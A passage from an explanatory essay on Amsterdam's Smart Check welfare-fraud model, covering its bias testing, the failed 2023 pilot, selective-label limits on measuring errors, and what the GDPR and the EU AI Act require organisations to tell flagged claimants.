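| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
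| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

These numbers are invented, but the city's weights changed in the same directions. Before reweighting, a feature would seem to predict a problem merely because it is more common among non-Western people. Afterwards, both groups have the same weighted share of problem cases, so using such a feature as a proxy for someone's background doesn't improve the model's predictions.

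Reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. It also widened the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong, and it made the model worse for full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city hadn't checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

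### The pilot, and why the city stopped

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. In earlier internal tests, the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the pilot, it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

The training data may explain the extra flags, because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that 7% of ordinary applications deserve investigation, compared with 50% in training, and that the applications that deserve it look the same in both groups, as do those that don't. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27. Changing the starting odds from even to 7 to 93 multiplies this by 0.075, which gives odds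 of 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. The city would then have been investigating people with a 9% chance of a problem as if the chance were above 50%. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was too low and says that raising it could easily have solved this part of the problem.

The direction of the bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Nobody has explained the reversal, though some of it could be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and 10% of the men were wrongly flagged, the gap would be 98 women against 80 men, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If 20% of the men were wrongly flagged, the probability would fall to about one in thirty.

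The city could stop the project without proof of bias because it had justified the project by promising a fair model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, and he wanted another 12 months of testing. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias.

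Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to reviewing applications without it. The city's analysis found that their mistakes also fell more often on women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, found this hard to accept, because returning to the old process also meant choosing to keep its biases.

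### The errors nobody investigated

These comparisons all concern people the model wrongly flagged. The city knew much less about people the model should have flagged but didn't. In the first test, experts reinvestigated only flagged applications. An unflagged person counted as correctly unflagged if a caseworker had also seen no need to investigate, so anyone both the model and the caseworker missed would appear in the table as correctly unflagged.

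*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the general problem of selective labels, which arises when past decisions determine whose true outcomes we can see. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medical researchers have long known a similar problem, called verification bias. It occurs because doctors give the definitive test only to some patients.

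Suppose that 90 of 1,000 applications contain a serious error. A model flags 100, and investigators find errors in 40. Caseworkers send another 30 to the investigators, who find errors in 10. The remaining 870 get no further check, although 40 contain errors.

| | On record | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 60 | 60 |
| False negatives | 10 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 6.3% | 6.6% |
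| False negative rate | 20% | 56% |

The recorded false positive rate is nearly right, but the recorded false negative rate is far too low, which no one could tell from the record alone. The false negative rate could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the 870 unchecked applications contained an error, to 96%, if all of them did. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise treats accuracy as a range that depends on what one assumes about the missing outcomes.

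De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling some of the gaps with cases on which experts consistently make the same decision. If caseworkers almost always approve a certain kind of application, one could treat approval as the correct answer. This seems reasonable where caseworkers are usually right, but it hides any mistake they all make.

Investigating a random sample of unflagged people would be more reliable, but the sample would have to be large. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains why in a related setting, where an AI labels records. One can check false positives by reading a sample of the few flagged records, but false negatives are scattered thinly among all the others. In the example, if investigators checked 200 of the 900 unflagged applications, they would expect to find about 11 errors and would estimate the total missed at between roughly 30 and 85.

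Reading a record harms nobody, but about 189 of those 200 people would be investigated despite having done nothing wrong, three times as many as the model wrongly flagged. The city would have to cause much more of the harm it was trying to reduce, just to measure one kind of error. A light check of documents applicants have already submitted would be easier to justify than a home visit, though it would find fewer errors.

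Lighthouse Reports infers that the pilot's threshold was too low, partly because there were many more false positives than false negatives. Selective labels also weaken this argument, because if few unflagged people were investigated, there would be few recorded false negatives at any threshold. The rise in the number of flags is better evidence that the threshold was too low.

### What each side received

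*Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that researchers have studied public-sector AI in welfare and employment extensively, but that independent evaluations of systems in use are comparatively rare. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

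Amsterdam, by contrast, gave the reporters several versions of Smart Check, along with its code and documentation. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent it their tests. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, city officials ran these tests on the real data and returned only totals. The reporters had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. Even so, they could audit Smart Check much better than ProPublica could audit COMPAS.

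The public could look up Smart Check in a national register. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists the kinds of data the model used, such as income and housing data, and describes which employees check a flagged application.

| | Auditors | The public | A claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Code and several versions | Kinds of data used | Which of their data led to the flag |
| Errors | Confusion matrices for eight groupings, on three datasets, before and after reweighting | A claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do | Nothing about how often such flags are wrong |
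| Individual cases | None | None | Their own |

The last column shows what the city's design made possible. According to the register, the algorithm made clear which data had led to a flag.

The city last changed Smart Check's register entry in September 2025, two years after it stopped using the model. In the entry, the city still claims that the model selects applications better than staff and treats almost all groups more equally. The pilot contradicted the first claim and cast serious doubt on the second, so a claimant would have got a more accurate picture of the model from a newspaper than from the register.

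### A group's error rate and one person's flag

Seeing the auditors' false positive rates might not have helped claimants. Suppose Sanne is Dutch and reads that the false positive rate for Dutch people is 26%. Like the clinic's flagged patient, she instead needs to know what share of flags are wrong, which is 40%.

But even 40% is an average over many different people. Bram, also Dutch, was correctly flagged because he forgot to report a savings account. Sanne was flagged by mistake, but the same figure applies to both. She also belongs to other groups, such as women and parents, each with its own error rate. Unlike any of these rates, her documents can show whether she filled in the form correctly.

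The group rate becomes more useful when combined with the reason for the flag. Here is an invented way of dividing the 346 flagged Dutch people in the earlier table:

| Main reason for the flag | People flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of addresses | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Anything else | 296 | 97 | 33% |
| All | 346 | 137 | 40% |

Sanne's three addresses contributed most to her score. If she learns only this, she might think the city has a good reason to suspect her. Learning that 40 of the 50 people flagged for this reason had done nothing wrong would give her an argument to put to the investigator. The city would have to calculate this figure for her, since auditors saw only totals by group and claimants see only their own case. An 80% chance that she did nothing wrong isn't proof, so the investigator would still need to look at her documents.

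### The right to information under the GDPR

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right to know whether an organisation makes automated decisions about them. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the expected consequences, at least for decisions covered by Article 22, which are those that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

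It's unclear whether this would have included Smart Check. The city said it made no automated decisions. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided about the benefit.

Article 22 can apply even when a human makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. A claimant could argue that the first employee drew strongly on Smart Check. The city could point to the employee's independent check and argue that an investigation isn't serious enough for Article 22 to apply. How often employees rejected the model's flags would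 be important evidence.

In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. The judgment, CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), records that Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It refused to reveal more, citing a trade secret.

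An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which people receive the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. Such a list might have shown whether the company treated similar people alike, but not how often the scores were wrong, because that depends on who later paid their bills.

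The Court took a different view of what makes an explanation intelligible. CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release, sets out the main points:

- The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- Simply handing over an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.
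- It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.
- If the organisation claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the passage in which the Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". This resembles a requirement of faithfulness. A company that explains its score with a plausible story, or with a second model that merely gives similar answers, would have trouble meeting it. Smart Check's points would meet it fairly easily if somebody put them into plain language.

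All of these requirements concern how the organisation reached a result. None of them obliges it to say how often such results are wrong.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, does cover error rates, but the information goes to the organisation that uses the system, called the deployer. Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system, called the provider, to give the deployer instructions that state the system's accuracy, the measures used to test it, and known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for specific groups of people.

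High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, so a new Smart Check would probably qualify. Amsterdam both developed and used the model, so the city would have written the instructions required by Article 13 for itself. The article doesn't give claimants a right to see those instructions. It also doesn't prescribe an error measure, although the choice of measure greatly affects how Dutch and non-Dutch applicants compare.

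Under Article 86 of the AI Act, someone subject to a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if the decision isn't solely automated, so the involvement of the city's three employees would not have been a reason to refuse an explanation.

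People whom the model wrongly flags may still find it hard to use the right to an explanation. Suppose investigators clear Sanne and she receives her benefit. The final decision was in her favour, but the investigation harmed her. She has a right to an explanation only if choosing her for investigation counts as a decision with significant effects. Someone who loses a benefit has a clearer claim to an explanation, even if the flag was correct.

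These duties were due to apply to systems such as welfare models from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers Article 13. It's less clear whether it also covers Article 86, because that article is in a separate chapter on remedies, but Article 86 may have little practical effect until the rules on high-risk systems apply.

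### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

The Court's suggestion about different data resembles a 2017 proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell to give people counterfactual explanations. Such an explanation names a small change in someone's data that would have led to a different result. The three argued that it could help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without requiring the organisation to reveal its whole model.

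For Sanne, it might be "If you had two addresses on file instead of three, you would not have been flagged." Suppose two addresses add 0.1 points instead of 0.5. Her total then falls to 0.1 and her score to 0.52, below the threshold of 0.56. If the third address is an old one that the city forgot to delete, she knows exactly what to correct, which is an advantage over a list of 15 features or an error rate for all Dutch people.

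The explanation depends on which change the city chooses to mention. Without her earlier benefits, Sanne's score would also be 0.52, but she can't change that she received them. The explanation also treats the threshold as fixed. At a threshold of 0.65, the city would not have flagged her on the same data. The Court refers to variation in the personal data, so an organisation could follow its suggestion without mentioning the threshold.

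Most importantly, a counterfactual explanation doesn't show how often the model is wrong. The sentence about two addresses would be true whether 40 of the 50 people flagged for their addresses had done nothing wrong or only 5 had. Sanne would also get the same sentence as someone with identical data who was hiding income. Many claimants probably wouldn't notice the omission, since most people in Xuan and colleagues' experiment overlooked what such explanations leave out.

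A city could fix this by adding a second sentence: "Last year, 40 of the 50 people we flagged mainly for this reason had done nothing wrong." It would already have these figures from its investigations, because wrong flags are the only errors that investigators reliably find. Neither Article 15(1)(h), as the Court has explained it, nor Article 86 clearly requires the city to tell her this.
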